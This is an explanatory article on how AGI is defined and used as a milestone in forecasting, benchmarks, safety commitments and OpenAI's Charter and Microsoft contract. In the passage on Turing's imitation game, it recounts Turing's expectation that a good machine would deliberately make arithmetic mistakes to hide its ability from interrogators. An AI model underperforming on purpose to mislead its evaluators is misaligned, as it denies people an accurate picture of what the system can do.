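# AGI definitions and capability milestones in forecasting and safety commitments

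## What it means to use AGI as a milestone

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for an AI system with broad human-level ability. The word "general" distinguishes it from narrow AI, which does one thing, such as filtering spam, reading postcodes or playing chess. The term caught on in the early 2000s among researchers who wanted to revive their field's old ambition of building a thinking machine. Since then, AGI has become a corporate goal, a term in a contract, the subject of surveys and forecasts, and a proposed point at which safety measures should tighten. In all of these uses it is a capability milestone, a level of ability that someone is supposed to notice and date when a system reaches it.

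It is hard to tell when AGI has been reached. IEEE's reference entry *Artificial general intelligence* describes AGI as a research objective with no agreed test. Part of the difficulty is that generality and level of ability are different. The journalist George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), contrasts the pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models (programs trained to predict the next word of a text), which were general but barely articulate. One Google executive Musser interviewed thinks AGI arrived with those early models, while other researchers in the article think today's far stronger systems still don't qualify.

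In a 2026 essay, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner compares AGI to a cloud that was easy to point at from a distance. Today's systems are inside it, past some people's definitions of AGI and well short of others'. Toner attributes this to the jagged profile of current AI, which is far above human level in some areas and far below it in others. If AI had progressed smoothly from the level of a mouse to a chimp to a human, one system might have met all the definitions at roughly the same time.

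### One system, several verdicts

Suppose a company builds a system that does 60% of paid office tasks better than the people who now do them, but cannot do any manual work. Is it AGI?

In Toner's list of rival definitions, Google DeepMind defines AGI as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". If office tasks are a fair sample of cognitive tasks, and "most" means more than half, then a system that is at least as capable as humans at more than half of office tasks meets this definition.

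OpenAI's Charter, the company's 2018 statement of principles, refers instead to "most economically valuable work", and valuable work includes roofing, nursing and driving. If office work makes up a share *s* of all valuable work, the hypothetical system covers 0.6 × *s*, which exceeds one half only when *s* is above about 83%. If office work is half of the total, the system covers 30% and does not qualify. Whether the system counts as AGI therefore depends on the make-up of the economy and on whether one counts tasks or wages, since 60% of tasks could easily account for 40% or 80% of the pay.

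Other definitions require physical skill. The "coffee test" associated with Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, requires a machine to enter an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. The office system fails this test, and would still fail it even if it could do 100% of office tasks.

Other definitions leave the matter open. *A Definition of AGI* sets the standard at the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and the 60% figure contains too little information about memory, reasoning and other abilities to apply that standard. Definitions also disagree about real systems. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to assess the claim that AI already outperforms a well-educated adult on many tasks under several families of definition. The evidence could support a verdict of AGI under definitions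 that count tasks, but not under those that require AI to match the adult's whole range of abilities.

### Three jobs for a definition

How much this matters depends on what the definition is for.

The term AGI can stay vague without much harm when it describes a research goal. Two laboratories that disagree about what counts as AGI can still hire from the same pool, read each other's papers and work in roughly the same direction. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term, told Musser that the human level is "an arbitrary point" anyway.

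Forecasting requires a precise definition of AGI, because everyone has to answer the same question. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), one common definition in expert surveys is a system that could do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. Aguilera Briones reports another survey wording, in which unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The second standard is stricter, so the same forecaster may give a much later date for it. The target can still be somewhat arbitrary, since a date for a well-measured ability is useful even if nobody would call that ability general intelligence.

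The demands on a definition are highest when it is supposed to trigger an obligation, because someone then has to pay, pause or hand something over, and whoever loses by a "yes" will look for gaps in the wording. Aguilera Briones distinguishes two such uses. A safety rule should act early, since a false alarm causes some delay while a missed one may do much more harm. Such a rule can be sensible even if it sometimes fires too soon. A contract or statute needs a yes-or-no verdict that independent judges would reach from the same evidence, so a false positive under either is a wrong decision.

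*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that 58% of the legal and policy instruments in its sample impose provisions on general-purpose AI without defining it. Even exact thresholds can differ between jurisdictions. The European Union and South Korea both single out powerful models by the amount of computing used in training, but the EU's threshold is lower, so a model between the two is classified as posing "systemic risk" in the EU and falls outside Korea's class.

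### From an ability to an obligation

An operational definition states which observations would show whether a claim is true. For example, a machine could count as translating contracts as well as a professional if bilingual lawyers, who don't know which translation is the machine's, prefer its version in at least half of 200 contracts. The physicist Percy Bridgman popularized operational definitions in 1927.

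Resolution criteria are the written rules for settling a forecasting question. For example, "Will a machine pass the lawyers' test before 2030?" might resolve as yes if a university group independent of the developer publishes a passing result by then, and as no if nobody has run the test.

The pass mark becomes a capability threshold when a consequence depends on it. For example, a translation agency might promise its staff paid retraining once machines reach the mark. The trigger is the event that puts the promise into force, here perhaps the publication of the university's report. A machine can reach the threshold before the trigger occurs. If it does so in March and nobody publishes a test until November, the staff wait eight months for retraining they already need.

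The hard part of using AGI as a milestone is choosing which observations to use. In *AGI is not a milestone* (AI Snake Oil, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor sort definitions by whether they rest on a system's impact on the world, its internal workings or its behaviour in controlled settings, and find fault with all of them. Impact depends as much on society as on the machine. For example, no system can do the whole job of a medical researcher if people refuse, rightly, to let it run large experiments on patients. Internal workings are hard to observe. The remaining option is behaviour, which in practice is measured with benchmarks, which are standard, scored sets of test problems. A question about "human-machine intelligence parity" on the forecasting site Metaculus, for instance, depends on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science.

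Such a question is easy to settle. Whether the exams measure intelligence is another matter.

### Construct validity and Goodhart's law

Social scientists call intelligence a construct. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains a construct as a theoretical quantity that, unlike a person's height, nobody can measure directly. Construct validity is the degree to which a test score is evidence about the construct the test is named for. Two standard checks date back to the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl in 1955. Scores on different tests of the same ability should rise and fall together, and they should be distinguishable from scores on tests of something else.

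*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example. AIME is a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model with full marks may still struggle with the same kind of problem when the numbers are large and inconvenient. Its score is therefore evidence of mathematical reasoning with convenient numbers, which is narrower than the label "mathematical reasoning" suggests.

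Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are rough, since two reviewers of the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The definition of AGI is among the most contested, which makes a test of it harder to validate. Tests borrowed from human psychology are of limited help because, as Aguilera Briones points out, a century of use shows that people can give them consistently, but doesn't show that the same question measures the same property in a machine.

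A valid test can also become invalid through use. In 1975, writing about British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once officials use it for control. The familiar version of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), on audits of British universities.

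This happens in more than one way. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises a taxonomy by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant with four routes, which are easy to picture with a school exam:

- Regressional: a score is ability plus luck and irrelevant skills, so choosing the top scorers also selects for the luck.
- Extremal: a link between score and ability that held for ordinary pupils breaks down at the very top.
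- Causal: good readers happen to own many books, but posting books to everyone doesn't make good readers.
- Adversarial: somebody cheats.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) lists the usual problems with AI benchmarks: training on public data that contains the test items, reporting results selectively, and tuning a model to its raters' tastes. Only some of these require bad intent, since public test questions spread across the internet and developers can train on them unintentionally.

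SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding test, had both problems. It consists of 500 real software tasks that OpenAI selected in 2024 with the help of professional engineers, and a model solves a task when its code passes hidden checks. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test. Engineers audited 138 tasks that one of the company's models did not solve reliably and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some checks required a function name that the task description never mentioned. The company also found that every leading model it examined could reproduce the official fix, or details of the task description, for at least some tasks.

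The bad checks lower the score and remembered answers raise it, so when the best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% over six months, outsiders could not tell how much of the rise came from skill. About 82 of the 500 problems are flawed, which limits a model that has not seen the answers to roughly 84%. A contract with its threshold at 85% would, in effect, have required a model that had seen them.

### When to believe an announcement

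News of a milestone often comes from the developer, who knows more about the system than anyone outside. Economists have a well-developed theory of when to believe people in that position. Cheap talk is a statement that doesn't itself affect the speaker's payoff, and it is informative only to the extent that the speaker and the listener want the same outcome. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, give the example of a firm, Rayco, hiring a worker, Sally, who alone knows whether her ability is high or low. If Sally would be miserable in a job that doesn't suit her, Rayco can just ask, because she has no reason to lie. But suppose the demanding job pays better, so that a low-ability Sally gets a payoff of 2 from it and 1 from the easy job, while Rayco gets 0 and 3 respectively. She will then claim high ability whatever the truth, so Rayco learns nothing from her claim.

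An AI company usually stands to gain from declaring AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor mention company valuations, market share and the recruitment of talent as reasons to do so. A company can also have reasons not to declare it, such as when the declaration would bring on regulation or end a profitable arrangement. Aguilera Briones notes that the same firm can lean towards telling investors that AGI has arrived and telling regulators that it is further off. A company's statement about AGI is therefore more credible when it goes against the company's interests.

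The simplest remedy is to check the claim. *Signaling Games* (Sobel 2007) gives the example of a doctor's framed diploma, which is believable because forging one carries heavy penalties. A signal can also be credible if sending it would hurt someone making a false claim more than someone making a true one. A warranty, for example, is cheap for a maker of good products and ruinous for a maker of bad ones. A lavish launch event costs both makers the same, so the audience learns very little from it. Opening a model to hostile outside testers and promising to publish whatever they find is much closer to a warranty.

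CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applied this reasoning to AI in 2023 and described four mechanisms. A developer can make a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break. It can sink money up front, for instance into testing facilities. It can take on later costs, such as continuing verification. It can also take on costs that it can recover through good conduct, such as investment in models that are easier to interpret.

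Announcements still aren't fully reliable. In a model by the economist Kartik, speakers who are penalized for lying still inflate their claims, and some of those at the top make identical claims, so listeners can't tell them apart. It helps to have verifiable claims for comparison. *Does Cheap Talk Affect Market Outcomes?* (2019) studied eBay sellers who promised part of the price to charity. Listings with unverifiable promises were less likely to sell, mainly in the months after Hurricane Katrina, when verifiable charity listings had also become common. Buyers had reason to be suspicious, since the sellers who made unverifiable promises also had lower quality ratings.

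### Five questions to ask of any milestone

Aguilera Briones proposes auditing a definition of AGI by its author, the interests that ride on the verdict, who certifies it, what outside check exists and who may revise it. A slightly different set of questions covers forecasts and safety commitments as well:

1. Who sets the milestone?
2. Who measures whether a system has reached it?
3. Who gains if someone declares it early, or late?
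4. Who can change it, and can they do so after seeing the results?
5. What follows when it is met?

A definition isn't wrong just because its author has a stake in it, and Aguilera Briones is careful not to assume that people choose definitions because they benefit from them. The company with the 60% office system may sincerely think that cognitive tasks are what counts. But if it chose that definition after seeing the test results, ran the test itself and raised money on the outcome, outsiders learn little from the word "AGI" that they didn't already know from the 60% figure.

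Narayanan and Kapoor think a declaration of AGI would give businesses and governments no reason to act. An atomic explosion was unmistakable and had immediate effects, they argue, whereas AI changes an economy only as people adopt it, over decades. That seems right for a bare announcement. It is less convincing where people have deliberately attached consequences to a milestone, as OpenAI and Microsoft did in their contract and as developers do in safety frameworks, their published policies linking levels of ability to required safeguards.

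## Definitions and tests of general intelligence before 2018

### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), in which Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland argued that arms races would become unstable once machines could run arms production by themselves. Gubrud defined advanced AGI as systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. The systems didn't have to be conscious, as long as they could replace people in jobs such as running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle.

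AI researchers arrived at the same phrase independently. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad, human-level abilities, provisionally titled "Real AI". In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls asking friends for something less controversial. Shane Legg, who had worked for Goertzel and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence", and the book came out under that title in 2005. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. "Strong AI" was the obvious alternative, but it made existing systems sound weak, and philosophers already used it for the thesis that a system that behaves as if it has a mind really has one.

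The new term was meant to exclude programs like Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. An AGI would learn new tasks itself. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) point out in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* that Deep Blue could not apply its skill to anything else unless people substantially reprogrammed it. Watson, the IBM quiz program that beat two *Jeopardy* champions in 2011, had the same limitation. Adams and colleagues compare the re-engineering needed to move Watson into insurance or call-centre work to performing brain surgery on a person before every new kind of task.

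### Four tests

The best-known test is much older than the term "artificial general intelligence". In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) considered the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game. A man and a woman sit in a separate room and type answers to an interrogator, who has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing's criterion is whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before. For example, if the man fools the interrogator in 30 games out of 100, the machine has to do the same.

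Turing also predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes of questioning. This was a forecast, though people sometimes treat it as the test's pass mark.

The imitation game is an operational definition, since anyone with enough interrogators could run it and count their errors. Passing would show that a machine can hold a conversation on almost any subject, because the interrogator chooses the questions. Failure would show much less because, as Turing conceded, a machine might think quite differently from a person and do badly for that reason, just as a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away by his slow arithmetic. A machine can also do better by hiding what it can do. Turing expected a good machine player to make arithmetic mistakes deliberately, and one of his specimen answers comes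 after a 30-second pause and is wrong by 100.

The verdict also depends on the judges. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, mention a contest in which a human failed because a judge thought no human could know so much about Shakespeare. The Loebner Prize, an annual competition based on the game, also had unsettled conditions for its $100,000 top prize. According to *What is AGI?* (2013), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a program would probably have to fool half the judges in a 30-minute conversation with sound and pictures, but the exact conditions would remain open until a program had won the $25,000 prize below it.

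*If Not Turing's Test, Then What?* (Cohen, 2005) reports that other critics found the imitation game too dependent on language and too detached from the physical world. The coffee test, which addresses this criticism directly, began as Steve Wozniak's 2007 remark that no robot would ever manage to make coffee in an unfamiliar house. Adams and colleagues turned the remark into a procedure. The householder agrees to the test but has no connection with the robot's makers. The robot has to knock, explain why it is there, find the kitchen and the supplies, make coffee to the householder's taste and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may physically help it. Most ten-year-olds can manage the task with a little practice. A robot that passed would show that its vision, movement, speech and planning work together in a place nobody has prepared. The procedure is specified almost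 well enough to run, but it lacks a pass rate, such as 45 houses out of 50.

Goertzel's robot student test, from 2012, requires a robot to enrol at a university, take classes "in the same way as humans" and earn a degree. Passing would be evidence that the robot could learn a range of subjects over several years, and the university would do the marking. But as it stands the test is only an illustration, because Goertzel didn't specify a university or a subject, and people could disagree about whether a system that passed the exams without attending the classes had met the "in the same way" condition.

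The employment test, proposed by Nils Nilsson, one of the field's early leaders, is the most ambitious of the four. Nilsson argued in 2005 that human-level AI would make it possible to automate most of the tasks people do for pay. The test concerns the ability to automate jobs, whether or not any employer does so, partly because many of today's jobs will disappear anyway. Sample occupations in Nilsson's lecture slides include convention planner, housekeeping cleaner, financial examiner and computer programmer. MIRI suggests that making the test operational would require a list of economically important jobs and a vocational exam for each, like the written and driving exams for a commercial driver's licence.

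Even then, a developer could write a separate program for every exam and add a switch to choose between them. Nilsson wanted to avoid this and argued for general-purpose systems that people could teach, but either kind of system could pass a fixed list of exams. Adams and colleagues recommend drawing the test environment from a broad class instead, for example by using an arbitrary preschool rather than one chosen in advance.

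MIRI listed the four tests in apparent order of difficulty: conversation, coffee, college, and employment. That order now looks doubtful because chatbots can write a student's essays but cannot physically make coffee.

### A score over all possible environments

Legg and his co-author Marcus Hutter wanted a measure that would apply to any system, with no human judges and no assumptions about language or bodies. From a collection of psychologists' definitions they distilled the idea that intelligence is an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then wrote this as a formula, summed over every environment μ in a set E:

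Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The symbols mean the following:

- π (pi) is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
- μ (mu) is an environment, a rule that takes the same history and gives a probability for each possible next observation and reward. The goal is part of the environment, because the environment determines what earns a reward.
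- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed reference computer.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit of program.
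- Σ means "add up", and Υ (upsilon) is the result, the agent's universal intelligence. It lies between 0 and 1.

In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent can choose "up" or "down" and earns a reward whenever its choice differs from its previous one. An agent that alternates gets every reward, one that chooses at random gets about half on average, and one that always repeats itself gets none. A very short program can describe this environment, so the environment has a relatively large weight in their measure of intelligence.

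Some weighting is unavoidable because infinitely many environments can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter justify their choice by Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the data. For example, most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers but gives 58 as the next, which would be scored as wrong on an IQ test.

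This weighting greatly lowers specialists' scores. Suppose there were only two environments, a simple one with K = 3 and a complicated one with K = 10, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/1,024. An agent that receives a reward of 0.9 in the simple environment and 0.1 in the complicated one scores about 0.113. A specialist that receives 0 in the simple environment and the maximum of 1 in the complicated one scores about 0.001. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a basic learning program that only keeps a table of which actions have produced rewards.

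Nobody can compute Υ exactly, because nobody can compute K in general. A tester can find a short program for a job but can't always prove that it is the shortest. That would require knowing what every shorter program does, and no general method can identify all the ones that run forever. The sum also has infinitely many terms.

The scores also depend on the choice of reference computer. Switching computers changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, but that can be enough to change which of two agents scores higher. On a computer with the rules of chess built in, chess would need only a very short program, so Deep Blue would score much higher. Legg and Hutter suggest using a very simple reference computer but admit that nobody has found an elegant solution.

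Several researchers sought a practical test based on this. Legg and Veness (2011) tried to approximate Υ itself in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. José Hernández-Orallo had already built the C-Test, which replaces K with a computable version that also counts a program's running time. It consists of letter puzzles of known complexity. For example, "a, d, g, j" continues with "m" and has complexity 9, while "a, a, z, c, y, e, x" continues with "g" and has complexity 12. People have taken the test, with plausible results. But the puzzles are passive, since an answer never changes what comes next, and Legg and Hutter think intelligence has to include acting on the world.

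The anytime intelligence test, by Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe, made testing interactive again. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which compares a recent model with the older tests, software generates a series of interactive environments, and the test accommodates agents of very different ability and speed. In computing, an "anytime" procedure gives a usable answer whenever someone stops it and a better answer the longer it runs, which is useful when the tester doesn't know how fast or capable the subject is. The test still bases a general score on many unfamiliar environments, but it uses only a finite sample of them.

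Even a perfect approximation of Υ would not show when AGI had arrived, because nobody knows where humans fall on the scale. Legg and Hutter wonder whether people would score much higher than some learning programs, since so much of the brain is specialised for human senses. Υ also gives less weight to environments that take longer programs to describe. Describing an office full of colleagues and clients would take an enormously long program, so being good at office work adds almost nothing to Υ. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor behind this weighting.

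### Chess and the AI effect

Chess was once a candidate milestone for general intelligence. In 1958 Allen Newell and colleagues wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". As late as 1976 the statistician I. J. Good thought a program of grandmaster strength would bring machine ultra-intelligence very close. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, but in 2013 MIRI still thought AGI was probably several decades away.

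This is the standard example of the AI effect, in which people stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once machines can do it. The same thing had happened with mental arithmetic long before.

One reading is that people are evading the result. Turing observed in 1950 that when someone explains how a machine could do something supposedly beyond machines, listeners lose interest because the method, which has to be mechanical, seems "rather base". By that standard, no machine could ever count as intelligent, whatever it did. Musser similarly describes a field that redrew the boundary after chess, Go and chatbots to keep humans and machines apart.

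The other reading is that people learned something about the test. Chess counted as evidence of general intelligence because people assumed that a good player must have abilities that are useful elsewhere. Deep Blue showed that this assumption was false. Legg and Hutter observe that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it. MIRI makes a similar point about self-driving cars, which an AI scientist in the 1960s might well have taken for AGI. Google's car relied on precise, pre-made maps of almost every road. *Beyond the Turing Test*, an essay on human-level AI, suggests that progress has taught us as much about the question of machine intelligence as about the answer.

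For chess, the second reading is more convincing. Decades before the match, Newell and colleagues had warned that there might be a trick to chess that was as unlike human thought as a wheel is unlike a leg. Changing the rules of the game also easily shows which ability the machine lacks. Anyone who drops a test after a machine has passed it should be able to name an ability that the test was meant to detect and the machine lacks, rather than object that the machine is only calculating.

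Revising a test is awkward once something depends on it, even when the revision is justified. MIRI's post leaned towards the employment test and stated the expectation that its working definition would be replaced within 20 years. That is reasonable in research, but a contract written on those terms would be of very little use.

### Level and generality

Chess was a poor test of general intelligence partly because it measured level of ability rather than generality. Goertzel has proposed separate formal definitions of the two, while Legg and Hutter's Υ combines them in a single score. If two environments have equal weight, an agent that earns 0.5 in both gets the same score as one that earns 1 in the first and 0 in the second. The graded scales that researchers proposed from 2023 onwards measure level and generality separately.

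In a 2023 essay, Google executive Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued that AGI began with the first large language models. Their evidence was that the models of the time could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that a language model, like a chess program, trains on a single task, but that predicting the next word of any text takes grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world. By his reasoning, a system that masters language can attempt an open-ended range of tasks, even if it does many of them badly.

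One objection is that people who lose their language through brain damage can often still do mathematics or play chess, so language doesn't seem to be what makes human intelligence general. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models are different because their linguistic and reasoning abilities aren't cleanly separated.

Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet or use so much computing power for a simple query. Legg and Hutter would reject the point about computing power, because in their view a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a person would not be more intelligent just because its brain is smaller. They do give credit for learning quickly from experience, but Υ measures only what an agent does once the test has begun, so a model's long training beforehand would not lower its score.

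Agüera y Arcas and Norvig make a good case that these models were general. Whether they were AGI depends on whether the term also requires a certain level of performance. Gubrud's definition did, and so did the older tests. Turing's test requires a machine to do as well as a man, and Nilsson's requires it to be good enough to do a paid job.

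## AGI in OpenAI's Charter and its contract with Microsoft, 2018 to April 2026

OpenAI also defined AGI in terms of paid work. Its Charter of April 2018 describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Jack Clark, who then worked at OpenAI, appended the Charter to testimony before Congress that month and described it as a document that "governs how we as an organization approach our mission" (Clark, 2018). A year later, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft used the same definition, and a great deal of money came to depend on it.

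### The definition, phrase by phrase

"Highly autonomous" suggests a system that works without much supervision, but the Charter doesn't specify how long it must run without help, whether an hour or a month. Autonomy also depends on what people allow. Suppose a bank has software that could approve loans by itself, but the law requires a loan officer to sign each one. The definition doesn't settle whether the software is autonomous while that law applies.

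The phrase "outperform humans" does not specify which humans. A system might outperform the average accountant but not the best one, or an accountant working without AI tools but not one who uses them. The phrase also does not specify how to judge performance. If a machine's translations are slightly worse than a professional's but arrive in seconds at a hundredth of the price, many customers will choose the machine, though a jury of translators would still choose the human. "Outperform" does at least require a system to do better than humans, not just match them. Fortune (2025) paraphrased OpenAI's definition as a system that does most economically valuable cognitive tasks "as well or better than a human". That standard is noticeably easier to meet because a system only has to match humans and does not have to do physical work such as plumbing.

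"Most economically valuable work" raises the same questions about tasks, wages and manual labour as the office system in the first section. It also doesn't specify the date at which the work is valued. When machines take over a task, its price usually falls, and it then makes up a smaller share of all valuable work. In an economy where people earn $100 billion a year, $60 billion of it from tasks that a new system does better, the system outperforms people at 60% of the work by value. If competition then cuts the price of those tasks to $10 billion, they make up 20% of the new $50 billion total, and the system no longer qualifies at current prices even though its abilities haven't changed.

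The Charter's plural "systems" could cover a collection of separate programs, one per occupation, which Nilsson wanted to avoid. The Microsoft contract uses the singular, "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). A single system would then have to do all of that work, although people could still argue about whether a main model and the specialised models behind it are one system or several.

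That 36-page contract dates from 2019 and became public only in 2026, as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The trial did little to clarify the definition. The Information reported that AGI was ever-present in the courtroom but was not discussed directly. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, treated the case as a possible breach of charitable trust and barred both sides from discussing AGI's risks in detail.

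OpenAI has described AGI differently elsewhere. When it announced Microsoft's investment in July 2019, OpenAI (2019) described a system that could master a field to world-expert level, and master more fields than any one person, "like a tool which combines the skills of Curie, Turing, and Bach". A system could outperform people at most paid work and still fall far short of this description. A March 2026 copy of the company's "About" page, stored by Longterm Wiki, describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans".

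### The promise to stop competing

In the Charter, OpenAI also committed to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race that left too little time for safety precautions. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but it gave "a better-than-even chance of success" within two years as an example of a typical trigger.

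The promise follows from the Charter's position that OpenAI would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped someone else build beneficial AGI. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, part of a campaign over OpenAI's corporate structure, cites the Charter as evidence that OpenAI had put its charitable purpose above competition and profit.

The sample trigger is hard to check because it is a forecast. Nobody can test for a 50% chance the way they can test for a model's ability. If OpenAI put a rival's chance at 40% and kept competing, and the rival succeeded 18 months later, OpenAI's estimate could still have been right, so this case alone would not show that the company had broken its commitment.

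The Charter doesn't name anyone to make the estimate, so the job would presumably fall to OpenAI, which is badly placed to do it. OpenAI would lose business if it concluded that a rival was close enough to AGI to trigger the promise. It can't see the rival's unpublished results, and the rival might exaggerate them to gain the help of OpenAI's staff and computers. OpenAI would also have to judge whether the rival was value-aligned and safety-conscious, and deciding that it lacked either quality would release OpenAI from the promise.

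OpenAI's Charter says the organisation's "primary fiduciary duty" is to humanity, which is a reason to prefer the board of its non-profit parent, now called the OpenAI Foundation, as the judge. But only two of the Foundation's 11 directors don't also sit on the for-profit company's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment from October 2026. Independent forecasters could give a more neutral estimate, but they would first need to be told which definition of AGI to use.

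The promise might not apply to a close race, which is the kind OpenAI was worried about. If a rival has a 55% chance of success within two years and OpenAI has a 60% chance, the rival meets the sample condition but may not be about to build AGI "before we do". OpenAI and the rival could then both keep competing.

The condition isn't far-fetched either. *OpenAI has an AGI problem*, an October 2025 article in The Verge, mentions a prediction by Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, that "powerful AI", his preferred term for something like AGI, could arrive as early as 2026. If OpenAI had thought the prediction more likely than not to come true, it would have had to ask whether Anthropic was the sort of project it had promised to help. But Amodei said only that powerful AI could arrive that early, not that it probably would, so OpenAI could have accepted his prediction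 and still decided that the condition wasn't met.

### Whether the promise still stands

On April 26, 2026, OpenAI published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), in which its chief executive lists five principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The Charter's promise to stop competing isn't among them. Altman doesn't mention the Charter, so it is unclear whether the statement replaces it or both apply.

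Some journalists took the omission as a withdrawal of the commitment. In *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, Desmarais (2026) treats the 2026 text as the successor to the 2018 one and concludes that OpenAI will no longer step aside for a safer project. heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) likewise describes Altman as rewriting the company's principles. OpenAI's public policy agenda of June 2026 lends this reading some support, since it names the five new principles as the ones that guide the company's work (OpenAI, 2026).

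On the other reading, OpenAI added a document and withdrew nothing. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026, four months after the new principles came out, and still contained the promise. The wording is the same as in an earlier copy in AGORA, an independent database of AI governance documents. Writing the day after the new principles appeared, the software developer Simon Willison also treated the Charter as a standing document and found it unchanged since at least March 2019 (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). Altman also promised in the new text that OpenAI would be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change". By that standard, OpenAI would have to say so if it had dropped its most striking commitment.

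The second reading fits the documents better, so the promise formally stands. Someone at OpenAI could still invoke it by quoting the Charter, but it seems unlikely to have much influence, because anyone who wanted to ignore it could cite the newer list.

In the new principles, Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with "governments, international agencies, and other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety or societal problems "before proceeding further with our work". This is broader than the old promise in one way, because it could apply even while OpenAI leads. It also suggests that OpenAI might hold back its own work. But Altman doesn't commit OpenAI to anything when such periods come. He gives no example of what would trigger one and doesn't entitle anyone to OpenAI's help.

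Dropping the old promise could be justified on principle. If two leading projects joined forces, fewer people would control AGI, and the first of the new principles is to resist such concentration. Desmarais notes that Altman had blogged earlier that month about AGI's "ring of power" and recommended sharing the technology widely so that nobody holds the ring. But Altman doesn't give this as a reason for leaving the promise out.

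### 2019: a licence that stopped at AGI

AGI had a much more concrete role in OpenAI's arrangement with Microsoft. In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI wanted to cover its costs without becoming a product company, so it planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as the preferred partner for selling them. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman told Fortune (2019) that the company had "the option but not the obligation to license any given technology".

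OpenAI's non-profit board, which had six members when VentureBeat wrote about it in 2023, had the power to decide whether a system was AGI. If it decided that one was, that system would be "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft", in OpenAI's words as quoted by VentureBeat. IP, or intellectual property, here includes the models, the code and the methods for making them. The technology commentator M.G. Siegler adds that the board was to consult Microsoft first, and calls the arrangement a huge conflict of interest. According to The Decoder, its original purpose was to keep a potentially world-changing technology from ending up solely with one profit-driven company.

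An early declaration of AGI would have favoured OpenAI, which could then have kept its most valuable system or licensed it to other companies. Microsoft would have benefited from a late declaration or none at all. Neither side seems to have worried much about this in 2019. The Information reports that Microsoft's executives had few reservations about the provision because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy.

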